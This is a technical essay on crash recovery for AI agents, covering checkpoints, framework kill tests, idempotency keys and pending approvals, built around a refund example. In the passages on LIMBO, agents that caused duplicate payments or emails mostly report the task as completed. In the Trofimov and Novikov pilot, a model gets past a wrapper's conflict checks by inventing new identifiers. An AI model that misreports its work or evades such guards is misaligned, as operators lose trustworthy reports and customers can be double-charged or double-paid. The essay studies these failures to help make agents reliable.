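van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, gives an example with a tool that scores transactions for fraud. The old version returns a score from 0 to 10, and the new version returns one from 0 to 100. An agent that scored a transaction at 10 before the update had found it as suspicious as possible. If the agent resumes with the new tool description, the same 10 looks reassuring. Nothing crashes and no error appears, so the agent may approve a fraudulent payment without anyone noticing.

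Changing the order of steps causes more visible trouble. Suppose the shop adds a fraud check between the approval and the payment while a refund is waiting for approval. If the process recorded the payment before it crashed, the new code reaches the fraud check and finds a payment result next in the journal. A runtime that compares each request with its recorded input, perhaps with a hash like AgentRewind's, can at least detect the mismatch and stop.

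Van Dongen recommends pinning each run to the version of the code it started with and sending only new runs to the new version. Her employer, Restate, sells a runtime that does this. Pinning prevents both kinds of mismatch, but the shop has to keep old versions running for as long as its longest wait, and a bug in an old version keeps affecting the runs pinned to it. If the shop adds the fraud check because criminals have started to exploit its refunds, it probably doesn't want last week's requests to skip the check. It may be better to cancel those runs before the payment step and start them again.

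### What journals, checkpoints and saved continuations lose

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints instead of a full journal. A checkpoint is a copy of the run's state at one point, typically the end of a step. A restarted process loads the latest copy and continues from it. (In ARIES, a checkpoint is instead a record in the log that shortens the analysis pass.) Checkpoints are simple, and they don't require the code to be deterministic, because the restarted process doesn't rerun earlier steps.

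Restarting from a checkpoint loses the work done since it was saved. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after sending the email, a framework that saves checkpoints only before and after the tool runs will start the tool again from the beginning, and the recipient will get a second email. If the runtime records each call in a journal, it returns the saved results of the first two calls and continues with the database write.

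The comparison favours the kind of product that Restate sells, but it holds only if the developer has made each of the three calls a separate journal step. A journal that records the whole tool as one step loses as much as the checkpoint does. If the process dies after sending the email but before recording it, neither method shows whether the email went out. How often progress is recorded therefore matters more than whether it goes in a journal or a checkpoint. A crash could leave the refund agent's payment, order update and email all in doubt if it records only at the end of each customer's case, but only one of them if it records after every external effect.

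Coarse checkpoints do more harm when agents work in parallel. If a planning agent starts ten research agents and the process dies when five have finished, the framework may redo some or all of their work, depending on when it saves. Repeating research mostly wastes time and tokens, but if the ten agents were issuing refunds, five customers could be paid twice.

A third method saves the program's continuation, which is its exact position in the code and the variables it still needs. A new process loads the continuation and carries on without rerunning earlier code. *Durable execution without history replay* (Abdelrahman, 2026) describes a prototype that does this. As the number of recorded steps rose from 10 to 1,000, the prototype's recovery time stayed between about 0.6 and 0.9 milliseconds, while replay time in Temporal rose from about 61 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds. The test used a small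 program state of about 4 kilobytes and left out the time needed to start a worker. Abdelrahman is also building a company around the method.

These savings would matter to a service that restarts thousands of long runs at once, but a customer who has waited all weekend for $80 won't notice 1.7 seconds. Saved continuations also depend closely on the code that produced them, and Abdelrahman lists handling new program versions as an unsolved problem. They don't help with a payment whose result never arrived, because the continuation and the journal both stop before that result.

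### Products that make agents durable

Several current products, including three announced in October 2026, offer some form of this recovery. They differ mainly in how much work the agent does between records.

| Product | What it saves | What happens after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Every step of a workflow, in an append-only history | It reruns the workflow code and supplies the saved results |
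| DBOS | Workflow state and step results, in a database | It reruns the workflow with the saved step results |
| Restate | Each model call and tool result, in a replicated log | It reruns the code to the unfinished step, on the original version |
| durable-harness | Completed model and tool calls, in a log | A new process reads the completed results and resumes the turn |
| Dapr for goose | Each completed turn of the conversation | It skips finished turns and continues the interrupted one |
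| Pi Durable | A checkpoint for each task, such as a model or tool call | It continues each unfinished task from its checkpoint |

Temporal, DBOS and Restate also run ordinary business processes, while the other three are made for agents. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* presents durable-harness as a layer that developers can add to existing coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. In Vercel's example, an agent writes a web page, opens a request to merge it and waits for automated tests. If the cloud function running the agent times out during the tests, the replacement function doesn't write the page again.

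The goose integration works in larger units. Goose is an open-source agent, and Dapr is a toolkit for distributed applications that includes a workflow engine. Schneider explains in *Introducing Dapr Durable Execution for goose* that each turn of the conversation is one durable step, and warns that outside effects within an interrupted turn still need protection against repeats. If a shop gave goose the whole refund as a single task, the payment, the order update and the email would all happen in one turn.

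Pi Durable reruns an interrupted tool call if the call is safe to repeat, and otherwise tells the model that the call was interrupted. This is a better default for a refund than automatic repetition, but it leaves a language model to decide what to do about a payment. The model should then check with the payment service whether the $80 refund went through, and it would be safer for the harness to enforce that check.

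### Tests of five frameworks

The promise that finished work won't run again is easy to test, because a tester can kill the process and count the effects. Khan did this with five agent frameworks in *Resume Means Resume*, after setting out six properties that a reliable resume feature should have:

- **Prefix continuation.** Recovery continues from the last recorded state, or rebuilds that same state from the log.
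- **Effect exactly-once.** No effect happens more than once on the same branch of a run, whatever the number of crashes.
- **Fork determinism.** If someone deliberately resumes from one saved point with two different answers, each branch follows its own answer.
- **Checkpoint validity.** The framework refuses to save a state that breaks the program's own rules about its data.
- **Consume-once.** A pause for an outside answer accepts only one, and stray repeats have no effect.
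- **Recovery determinism.** Two recoveries from identical records make the same decisions.

The second property only guarantees at most once, since a framework that never resumed anything would satisfy it, so Khan adds a requirement that runs eventually finish. Fork determinism and consume-once matter most for approvals, where Khan found that several processes could each act on a single approval.

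The tests used fixed Python tasks instead of a language model, so no result depended on a model's output. To count effects, Khan had the tasks write to an effect ledger, a small database separate from both the framework's storage and the process's memory. In the kill tests, the effect was adding a row to the ledger, so a duplicate row meant the effect had happened twice, even if the framework's own records showed no problem.

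#### LangGraph

LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of steps called nodes and saves its state as it goes. In a run with two tasks, version 1.2.9 saved five times. Khan repeated the run, killing the process with SIGKILL once after each of the five saves and resuming in a new process each time. The run was already complete after the fifth save. After each of the first four, the resumed run reached the end but repeated work that had already taken effect.

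In another test, Khan killed the process only after the first task's result was safely stored on disk. The resumed run still repeated the task, taking the ledger from one effect to two, so an unsaved result doesn't explain the repeat. According to LangGraph's documentation, on resuming "you don't re-run the successful nodes". That was true when a run paused for a person and then continued, because LangGraph looked up the finished results. After a crash, LangGraph didn't use those results, even though they were on disk.

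An earlier promise from LangGraph's developer has a similar limit. LangChain's *Improved message handling, checkpointing of pending writes, and metadata rendering* guarantees that when several nodes run in parallel, finished ones won't be redone if another fails. In Khan's tests, this held when a node raised an error and the same process tried again, but not when the process died. A developer who tested the feature by raising an error would have wrongly concluded that it also worked after a crash.

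A more reliable database wouldn't fix this. Khan got the same result with storage in memory, in SQLite and in PostgreSQL, and traced it to the part of LangGraph that runs the graph, above the storage layer. A refund agent's payment node could therefore run again after a crash even though its confirmation was on disk.

#### CrewAI

CrewAI's documentation says that restoring from a checkpoint resumes a run "without re-running completed work". In version 1.15.2, Khan ran a flow whose first step added 1 to a counter and whose second step added 10. CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first step finished, and then the second step failed. After restoring the checkpoint, CrewAI ran both steps. The counter ended at the correct value, 11, but the ledger showed that the first step's effect had happened twice.

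The counter was right because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values instead of continuing from the saved ones. The counter restarted at 0, and the two steps brought it to 11. If the first step had paid a customer $80, the customer would have received $160, and nothing in CrewAI's state would have looked unusual. The first step also ran twice when Khan killed the process with SIGKILL. Khan checked six releases from April to July 2026 and found the duplication in every one that could restore a run from a checkpoint.

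CrewAI's older feature for saving state made the same mistake. It kept the 1 from the first step, ran the step again and finished at the wrong total, 12, which made the mistake easier to spot. The failure that gives the correct total is probably more dangerous, because a shop that checks only the agent's records would find nothing to investigate.

#### LlamaIndex, pydantic-graph and AutoGen

LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 behaved as documented. If a step pauses partway through to wait for an outside event, restoring the run restarts that step from the beginning, so according to the manual, developers should make the code before the wait safe to repeat. In Khan's test, the effect happened twice. Splitting the work into two steps, with the wait between them, avoided the repetition, so a developer who reads the manual can put the refund in its own step after the approval.

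Version 1 of pydantic-graph never repeated a finished effect in these tests, but only because it sometimes could not resume. Runs resumed and completed correctly when the process died between steps, but when it died inside a step, the framework could not restore the file it had written. Agents spend most of their time inside steps, waiting for a model or a tool, so most crashes would probably leave a run that cannot resume.

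For a refund, that refusal is closer to fail-safe than a silent second payment, as long as someone notices the stopped run and finishes the case by hand.

Microsoft's AutoGen AgentChat leaves the storage of saved state to the application. Restoring the same state twice caused no extra effects, and AutoGen raised an error when Khan gave it a tampered state. By contrast, when Khan ran a LangGraph node that put an empty value into a list meant to hold only text, LangGraph saved it without raising an error. When this happened in the middle of a run, an error appeared one step later and LangGraph could no longer read the run's history, so a checkpoint like this can survive a crash and still be useless for recovery.

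#### A comparison with DBOS, and later releases

Khan also ran a similar task on DBOS 2.27.0. The process finished its first step, saved the result and was waiting for a person's decision when Khan killed it. A new process recovered the run, and the first effect appeared only once in the ledger. Responding to the decision took between 2.9 and 5 times as long as with LangGraph's own storage, a modest slowdown for an agent that has been waiting hours for an answer.

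The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that DBOS would have passed every test that LangGraph failed. LangGraph also recovered correctly when it was killed while waiting for a person, and repeated work only when it was killed at other points. Khan notes that DBOS still relies on the developer to keep external effects from being repeated, so a kill after a payment but before it is recorded could cause a duplicate payment in DBOS too.

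These tests show that the failures exist in particular versions, but they don't measure how often real agents encounter them. The effects were rows in a test database, not payments through a service that might reject duplicates. Khan has also written a package that repairs some of LangGraph's faults, and so has an interest in showing that repairs are needed. Still, the core finding is simple to check, and user reports are consistent with it. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) covers 27 public reports of agents resuming from checkpoints, only one of which described a full recovery.

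The frameworks have changed since Khan tested them in July 2026. Version 2 of pydantic-graph drops the persistence feature. LangGraph had reached version 1.2.22 by 14 November. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes that release as a streaming fix and speed improvements, and doesn't mention crash recovery. Up to a dozen releases came between the version Khan tested and 1.2.22, and one of them may have changed how LangGraph resumes. A shop that uses LangGraph to pay refunds should kill a test run after the payment step, resume it and count the payments.

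## Idempotency keys and who assigns them

A harness that has lost the reply to a refund request can safely send it again if the payment service recognises the second request as a repeat. The harness makes this possible by attaching an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time it sends that refund. The key gives no protection if the retry carries a different one. Agents are prone to this mistake because a model that rewrites the request after a failure may also write a new key.

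### How a service recognises a repeat

Suppose the harness sends the payment service a request to refund $80, with the key "return-4471". The service has no record of that key, so it pays the customer and stores the result under the key. The harness then crashes, and its replacement sends the same request with the same key. The service finds the stored result and returns it without paying again. Lead Bank, which accepts requests from other companies' programs, promises to return an identical response in this case and perform no new operation.

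If the retry uses the same key but changes the amount to $75, returning the old receipt would be misleading and making a second payment would defeat the key's purpose. Lead Bank and the payment company Stripe both return an error instead. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, this check is meant to prevent accidental misuse. A harness should therefore save the whole request along with the key. If a model rewrites the request and changes only the refund note from "item returned" to "returned item", the service may reject the retry, which avoids a second payment but leaves an error for someone to resolve.

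A failed attempt doesn't always use up its key. Stripe stores a result only after it has begun to execute the request, so the harness can retry with the same key if the request failed validation or conflicted with another that was still executing. Such a conflict can easily happen after a crash, when the replacement harness sends its request while the service is still working on the original request.

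Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and then treats a request with that key as new. Lead Bank's keys last 48 hours. Those of the billing company Chargebee last 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If the refund harness crashes at six on Friday evening and restarts at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed, and none of the three services is guaranteed to recognise the repeat. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to retry with the same key and parameters for the first 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened to the original request. A harness can follow this advice only if its journal records when it first sent the request.

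### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, a harness can check the payment service's records before it retries, and send the refund again only if the first one isn't there. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li of Microsoft proves that no method of this kind can guarantee a single payment while the original request may still be in flight.

Suppose the refund request times out at time *t*₀ and the service accepts no keys. The service's records lag behind its payments by *λ*. Two worlds are possible. In the first, the service never executes the request. In the second, it executes the request late, at *t*₀ + *δ*. The shop wants a harness that always completes the refund in the first world, within a time *T*. Li's proof runs as follows:

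1. In the first world the customer gets the money only if the harness resends the request, so the harness must do so by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the second world the late payment appears in the records only at *t*₀ + *δ* + *λ*. If *δ* is greater than *T* + *λ*, every check up to the harness's deadline gives the same answer in both worlds.
3. The harness can act only on what it observes, so it resends the request in the second world too.
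4. The service then executes the original as well, and the customer has $160.

For example, a harness might check the records for five minutes before it resends a request, and the records might lag by two minutes. If the original request waits in a queue for eight minutes, the harness will find no record of it and resend it, so the action may be carried out twice. A harness that checks for longer will fail in the same way if the request waits in the queue for long enough.

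Without a key, the harness can avoid paying a refund twice in two ways. If the service guarantees that no request stays in flight for longer than *Δ*, the harness can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and check then, though Li notes that few services document such a limit. The harness can also pass doubtful refunds to a person, but this leaves a customer whose refund has not gone through waiting.

A key removes the dilemma because the harness can resend without finding out what happened to the original request. Li's second proposition assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under those assumptions, a harness that resends with the same key until it receives a reply causes exactly one effect. The late original and all the retries carry the same key, so at most one of them moves money, and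 the harness doesn't stop until the service confirms that one has. This works only if the original request also carried the key and the service keeps the key for as long as the retries last.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn this reasoning into a rule for judging a single retry. Let *W* be the set of worlds that fit everything the harness has observed. A retry *a* is justified if

ProtectedReplay(*a*), or for every *w* in *W*: Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*).

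The first condition holds if the retry carries the original key and the service still honours it. The second holds if, in every possible world, the original attempt has ended and changed nothing. A search of the ledger that finds no refund doesn't meet the second condition, because the refund may still be on its way or the ledger may be out of date. Applied to the $80 refund, their scoring gives these final payments:

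| What the harness does | Original never ran | Original still in progress | Original paid, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends with the original key | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Resends with a different key | $80 | $160 | $160 |
| Leaves the case open | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Treats the refund as done | $0 | $80 | $80 |

The same amount of money moves in the last two rows, but an open case can still lead someone to pay the customer in the first column, while a closed one probably won't. Liu and colleagues also count a retry with a different key as unjustified even when it happens to pay only $80, because the harness had no evidence that it would.

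### What agents do when a reply goes missing

Li measured how often agents go wrong here with LIMBO, a set of six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployments. The agents carried out everyday tasks, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO introduced faults at the services and counted the effects in a ledger hidden from the agent. The 25,930 runs covered nine models from five companies, in a minimal harness and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

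LIMBO's faults affect the service while the harness keeps running, so the agent still has its whole conversation, including any key it sent, when it decides what to do. A harness that crashes can lose the conversation and the key as well as the reply, so the figures may be too optimistic for crashes.

The six frontier models dealt well with a plain lost reply and badly with less familiar faults:

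| Fault | What the agent sees | Runs with a duplicate, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but its reply is lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acts, but reports a server error | An error | 8% |
| The service acts after the timeout | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | A success | 74% |

These models usually check whether a request took effect before they resend it. When a reply is lost, the effect is already there, so the check finds it. Two weaker models duplicated the effect in 18 percent of runs with a lost reply and in 47 percent of runs with a misleading server error.

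When a request takes effect late, an agent that checks before then finds nothing and sends a second one. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them relied on records that lag, and had waited out the lag starting from the error. But the lag only starts once the request takes effect. For example, LIMBO's mail service sent a late email 90 seconds after the request, and its Sent folder ran up to two minutes behind, so the email might not appear until 210 seconds after the request. An agent that waited two minutes from the timeout would check too early.

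If the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives an ordinary confirmation and has no reason to check anything. Only a key on the first request can prevent the duplicate, so a harness that adds keys only to retries won't protect against this fault.

Under faults in which the service had acted or would act, frontier models duplicated 13 percent of writes when they had no records to check, but about 30 percent of non-idempotent writes when they did. Without records, they asked a simulated operator for help in 87 percent of cases, whereas they trusted available records even when those were stale.

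#### The effect of offering keys

In LIMBO's basic version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that could cause harm if repeated accept a key. Li built a second version in which all eleven accept one, and ran four of the models on both. Agents attached a key in 98 percent of runs without further prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The rate fell from 61 to 9 percent for late requests and from 74 to 7 percent for double deliveries.

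None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. An idempotency key has to identify the operation rather than the attempt, so both attempts need the same key. Gopnal Swamy had already concluded from IdempotencyBench (2026), a test with scripted agents, that keys protect only if they stay the same across retries, and Li's result supports this with real models.

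The choice of harness mattered much less than whether writes accepted idempotency keys. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 35 to 37 percent of the relevant runs produced duplicates in each of the four harnesses, and none did once every write accepted a key. This suggests that a shop running the refund agent gains more by choosing services that accept keys than by switching harnesses.

Some added safeguards made results worse. Many client libraries resend a request after a timeout without notifying the program that called them. When Li added such retries beneath the model, the share of runs with every effect exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent, because the second request went out before the model had seen an error. Another layer checked the service's records before any identical retry, and notified the model that it would do so. The model relied on this check, which could not detect a request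 still in flight. GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help after late requests in 3 percent of runs instead of 12, and its duplicate rate for these requests rose from 50 to 71 percent.

Each LIMBO task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without it, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent for faults that the agent could resolve by checking, and from 58 to 71 percent for late requests. Most people don't include one when they give an agent a job.

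The agents' reports usually gave no sign of the duplicates. In 90 percent of the 1,279 runs that caused a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80 percent it also listed no operation as uncertain. A shop that relied on such reports would miss most double refunds unless it noticed them on its bank statement.

In LIMBO, repeating a refund does no harm because the billing service refunds a whole charge at a time and rejects a second refund of the same charge. The $80 refund, by contrast, could go through twice if the returned item was one of several in a larger order and the payment service accepts partial refunds.

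### Waiting compared with keys

Li also measured how well waiting works as a substitute for keys. A layer in the harness held back each repeated write until a set time after the original request, then checked the records and let the write through only if the effect was missing. In one set of runs, late requests always landed after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives the share of runs in which every effect happened exactly once, and the average simulated time per run.

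| Policy | Fixed delay: success | Fixed delay: minutes | Varying delay: success | Varying delay: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys available, the agent decides | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
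| Keys available, the harness attaches them | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

Waiting two minutes worked better than using keys the way the agents did when the delay was short and known. But when the delay was unpredictable, even waiting an hour was less reliable than using a key and took more than thirty times as long. Li chose the spread of the delays, so the exact figures would differ for a real service. The proof, however, applies to any service with no upper limit on its delays, where a longer wait reduces the risk but cannot eliminate it.

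A crash changes this comparison because the harness's downtime counts towards the wait. If the harness restarts within minutes of the crash, the key still works and the payment records may be out of date. After a weekend, the key may have expired, but a late refund has almost certainly either gone through or been lost, so the records are probably reliable. A harness could therefore resend with the key soon after a crash and check the records after a long outage, which is more or less what Stripe recommends.

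The confirmation email is harder to handle because LIMBO's mail service, like many real ones, does not support idempotency keys. The harness can wait and check the Sent folder before resending, or accept an occasional duplicate.

### Saving the key before the request

Lead Bank and Chargebee both recommend random keys. A random key works well if the harness writes it to the journal before sending the request. If the tool's code generates the key at the last moment and keeps it only in memory, a crash destroys the key, and the replacement cannot mark its request as a repeat.

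*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested this with real process kills, which LIMBO left out. The harness gave each action a unique identifier and hashed it together with the request's contents to form the key. In 200 trials with crashes and replayed requests, the full set-up never repeated an effect. Simpler set-ups, which kept no durable record of actions and did not suppress repeats, repeated effects in 117 trials. The results were the same on Windows and Linux.

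There were no duplicates in 300 trials that removed the harness's own record of actions but kept the idempotency keys. But in all 170 trials that tested for missing records, the action had taken effect at the service and the harness had no completed record of it. Full protection reduced throughput to about one-seventh of that of the least protected set-up, although part of the slowdown came from sealing the records against tampering.

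These trials replayed recorded model replies, so no model could change an identifier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also assumes that identifiers stay the same in its advice to agent developers. It treats a stable key as the detail everything else depends on, and says an agent that delegates part of a job should pass on its key or one derived from it. The advice is sound, but someone still has to decide which key belongs to which operation.

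### Keys chosen by the model

The simplest arrangement is to let the model supply the key with the request. Liu and colleagues tested how well models keep to the original key when they are also shown another. They told the model that a request had timed out, explained the service's rules in full, and gave it the original key. In some prompts they added a second, invalid key, which they described in various ways. Each prompt asked for one decision about a software task, such as starting an automated test run or posting a review comment.

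GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, and in 39 of 40 when the prompt described the second key as an "Alternative key string". When the label was "Candidate recovery key", it used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, sent the invalid key in 11, and left the case unresolved in 19. Across three similar labels, it made 27 correct decisions out of 120. The service's rules were the same every time and included an explicit statement that a request sent under one key is not protected against a duplicate sent under another.

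Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so the weakness appeared in only one model in one configuration. However, a resumed agent's transcript may well contain keys from other customers' refunds, and if the harness fills in the key itself, the right key doesn't depend on which model the shop uses.

Models also replace keys after real interruptions. In the preprint *When to Cross the Rubicon* (2026), cited by Trofimov and Novikov in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues injected crashes around tool calls and found new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. They proposed that the runtime, rather than the model, should control an operation's identity. They also found that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a test for customer-service agents, accepted a run with a duplicated refund.

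#### Harm after ordinary code errors

Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures in recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps in which agents write Python code to shop, send messages and make payments. One block of code might save a delivery address, put a product in the cart and then buy it. If the purchase raises an error, the address and the full cart remain, and the agent often rewrites the whole block. These failures are exceptions in the agent's code. The process keeps running and the model can read the error message, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a harness crashes or is killed.

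They sampled 200 of about 1,900 such failures and compared the state of the apps before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. The databases showed that in 145 cases the block had changed something before it failed. The outcome was clear in 143 of these, and in 30 of those the agent's recovery did harm. Weighted to match the whole collection, the rate of harm was 24.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 15.6 to 34.4.

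Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated an effect. Four deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, and an idempotency key offers little protection against that.

The rate is not a good estimate for current agents. Most of the collection comes from models released before 2025, and only nine of the 200 sampled failures involved models from 2026. Language models also did most of the labelling, although one researcher reviewed every harmful case. The study provides stronger evidence that unforced errors produce the same duplicates as injected faults, and that agents rarely repair them. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the run in any of the 30 harmful recoveries.

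In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov then required a model to assign identifiers to its operations. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, continue from 17 of the failures. If the model reused an identifier, a wrapper around every write returned the stored result, or reported a conflict if the arguments were different. Of the 17 recoveries, 6 did harm without the wrapper, 5 did with it, and 7 did when the wrapper also rejected any write that did not go through it. These differences are too small to mean anything by themselves, but the transcripts show why the wrapper failed to help. The model gave a repeated write a new identifier, so the wrapper treated it as a new operation. When the researchers set the correct identifiers for the failed block themselves, the wrapper reported three conflicts over repeated work, and the model got past all three by choosing a new identifier.

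### Keys made from the content of the call

A harness can compute the key from the request instead of letting the model choose it. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover, includes a method that hashes the task number, tool name and arguments. This method assumes that identical arguments within one task mean the same operation. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) lets each tool's definition list the fields that go into the key, and by default returns the saved result for any repeat within 24 hours.

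The assumption fails for the refund agent if a customer returns two identical items at $80 each. The second refund has the same order number and amount as the first, so the service returns the first receipt. The agent reports two refunds, but the customer receives only one. If the key instead covers every field and the model rewords the note, the retry gets a new key and the customer may receive $160 for one item.

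Trofimov and Novikov checked how these errors would balance out in their sample. For each of the 132 harmful writes, they looked for an earlier successful call that would have had the same content-based key, but they did not run such keys live. With a strict comparison, they found a match for 100 of the writes, including 96 of the 113 duplicated writes. The key would have caught every harmful write in 14 of the 30 harmful recoveries, and looser comparisons raised that number to at most 18.

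The same keys would also have matched at least 250 writes that the tasks required, across 30 runs. In a typical case, an agent emptied the shopping cart, had an order rejected, and needed to add the same product again for the next attempt. With a content-based key, the shop would have returned the old confirmation and left the cart empty.

Changing which fields are compared only trades missed duplicates for wrongly blocked requests, or the reverse. One agent repeatedly created the same address under new names, and only a comparison that ignored names and streets could match the copies. That comparison treats any two new addresses as the same, so it would also block a customer who really has two.

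### Keys made from a call's place in the program

Jiang and colleagues, whose platform runs programs written by a model, identify a call by its position instead. Each call has an identity with three parts, *ι* = (*σ*, *π*, *ω*):

- *σ* is the callsite, which consists of the function that contains the call, the blocks around it and its number within the innermost block.
- *π* is the path through any parallel branches.
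- *ω* counts how many times the same call has already run on that path, as in a loop.

If a program refunds 20 customers in parallel, the seventh customer's refund is identified by the callsite of the refund call, the path for the seventh branch and the count 0. This identity stays the same if the branches finish in a different order, someone reformats the code, or the model rewords the refund's note. Two identical refunds for two identical items have different identities because they come from different branches or loop iterations.

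When the program runs again, the platform looks up each call's identity. If it finds a record with the same contents, it returns the recorded result. If the contents differ, it stops the run. If there is no record, it makes the call. A crash can still leave a call with no recorded result. The platform could then resend the call under a key based on its identity, and the service would suppress the duplicate.

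The scheme can mistake finished requests for new ones when a model repairs its own program. In one test, four image requests ran in parallel and the last one failed. The model's repair moved the request into a new helper function, a routine change that doesn't affect the result. But the callsite includes the name of the surrounding function, so the three finished requests would have looked new and the platform would have paid for them again. A check that compares the new program with the recorded calls stopped the repair before it incurred any charges.

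Jiang and colleagues prove that no identity the platform can compute from a call's immediate surroundings resolves this conflict. An identity that stays the same when a call moves into a helper can depend only on things the move doesn't change: the kind of call, its contents, its parallel path and its count. Two calls in different parts of the program can match on all of these, in which case they share an identity and the second receives the first one's result. To tell them apart, the identity has to include their position in the code, and then it changes when the code moves.

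They ran four repairs of real model-written programs under four kinds of identity to compare the costs:

| Identity based on | Repeated calls | Results taken from the wrong call | Runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the program, with the check | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Order of arrival | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line number | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Four repairs are too few to estimate rates, but the kinds of failure match the proof. For refunds, the stopped run in the first row is the easiest to accept, because an employee can review it before any money moves. The two wrong results in the second row would be refunds that customers never received.

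Another test used 30 tasks in which a program made two calls with identical contents. In 15 of them the calls had different purposes. Identifying calls by content failed all 15, while identifying them by position passed all 15. In the other 15 tasks the second call was a needless repeat. Both methods completed these tasks, but identifying calls by position resulted in twice as many calls. The platform therefore also keeps a list of earlier contents for each position, and by default it blocks a repeat at that position if the call has side effects.

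### Tying the key to the return

Many agents request one tool call at a time instead of writing programs, so a call has no position in any code. The nearest equivalent is its entry in the journal. A new process can find the interrupted request there and resend it with the saved key. If the process queries the model again instead, the harness has to determine whether the model's new request is the same operation.

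A shop can settle this with an identifier that exists outside the agent. The harness can build the key from the return number and the item's line on that return, for example "return-4471-item-1". The key stays the same if the model rewords the request or a new process takes over, and two identical items get different keys. Jiang and colleagues count this kind of identity among those that survive when code is moved, but they point out that it depends on a declaration the runtime can't verify. A developer has to declare that one line of a return justifies one refund, and the harness has to take the return number from the shop's records, not from the model's output.

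This also makes corrections more deliberate. If an employee discovers that the refund should have been $75, the service will reject the new amount under the old key. Stripe advises finding out what happened to the original request, if its outcome is still unknown, before sending the corrected one with a new key.

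## Approvals that are pending when the agent dies

A stable key keeps the payment service from paying one refund twice, but an employee still has to approve the refund, and the harness has to save the answer. Approval is usually the longest step in the run, so a crash at a random moment will most likely happen while the harness is waiting for approval. If the answer is lost, someone has to give it again. Saving the answer badly can do more harm, because a saved "yes" can authorise the same payment again after it has gone out.

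### Four crashes around one approval

A harness can hold a pending approval in memory, with the process running and the question on someone's screen. Or it can park the approval by saving the run to storage, ending the process, and resuming the run when an answer arrives. The table shows what happens to the $80 refund in each of four crashes, assuming someone or something restarts the agent afterwards.

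| When the harness dies | Approval held in memory | Parked approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employee sees the request | The request disappears, and the agent has to start the case again | A new process shows the saved request |
| While the request waits | The run disappears, perhaps leaving a button that does nothing | The request stays open, and the answer starts a new process |
| After "yes", before the refund | The answer disappears, and the employee has to repeat it | A new process finds the answer and issues the refund |
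| After the refund, before the harness marks the answer as used | The employee gets the same question again, and a second "yes" pays twice | A new process finds an unused "yes" and may pay again without asking anyone |

Parking works better in the first three rows. It is arguably worse in the last row, because a harness that lost the answer has to ask an employee, who may remember approving the refund an hour earlier. Marking the answer as used before paying would again only replace a possible double payment with a possible missed one.

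Several current toolkits support parking. In OpenAI's toolkit, a run that needs approval stops and returns the pending tool calls with a snapshot of its state. The developer passes the snapshot back after the decision, according to OpenAI's *Results and state*. A snapshot helps only if the application stores it durably. Anthropic lets a developer's code answer a tool request with "defer", which ends the turn so that the call can resume later. Agno, an agent framework, can also create a separate approval record in a database, and a client resolves that record before continuing the run.

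A pending approval need not hold up other work. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives an identifier for the approval and can work on other tasks until a decision arrives. A refund agent could process other returns over the weekend while one refund awaits approval.

Three of the five frameworks that Khan tested can park a run while it waits for approval, and all three recovered correctly when the process died during the wait. The pending approval request survived, earlier effects did not repeat, and the approved effect happened once. A second answer sent after the run had finished did nothing.

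### Sixteen effects from one approval

A harness can easily receive the same approval twice. An employee may double-click the button, a message queue may redeliver the click, or a server may start a replacement for a process that was only slow. The harness should accept one copy and ignore the rest. In Khan's tests, LangGraph 1.2.9 accepted only one copy when the copies arrived one after another, but not when several processes delivered them at about the same time.

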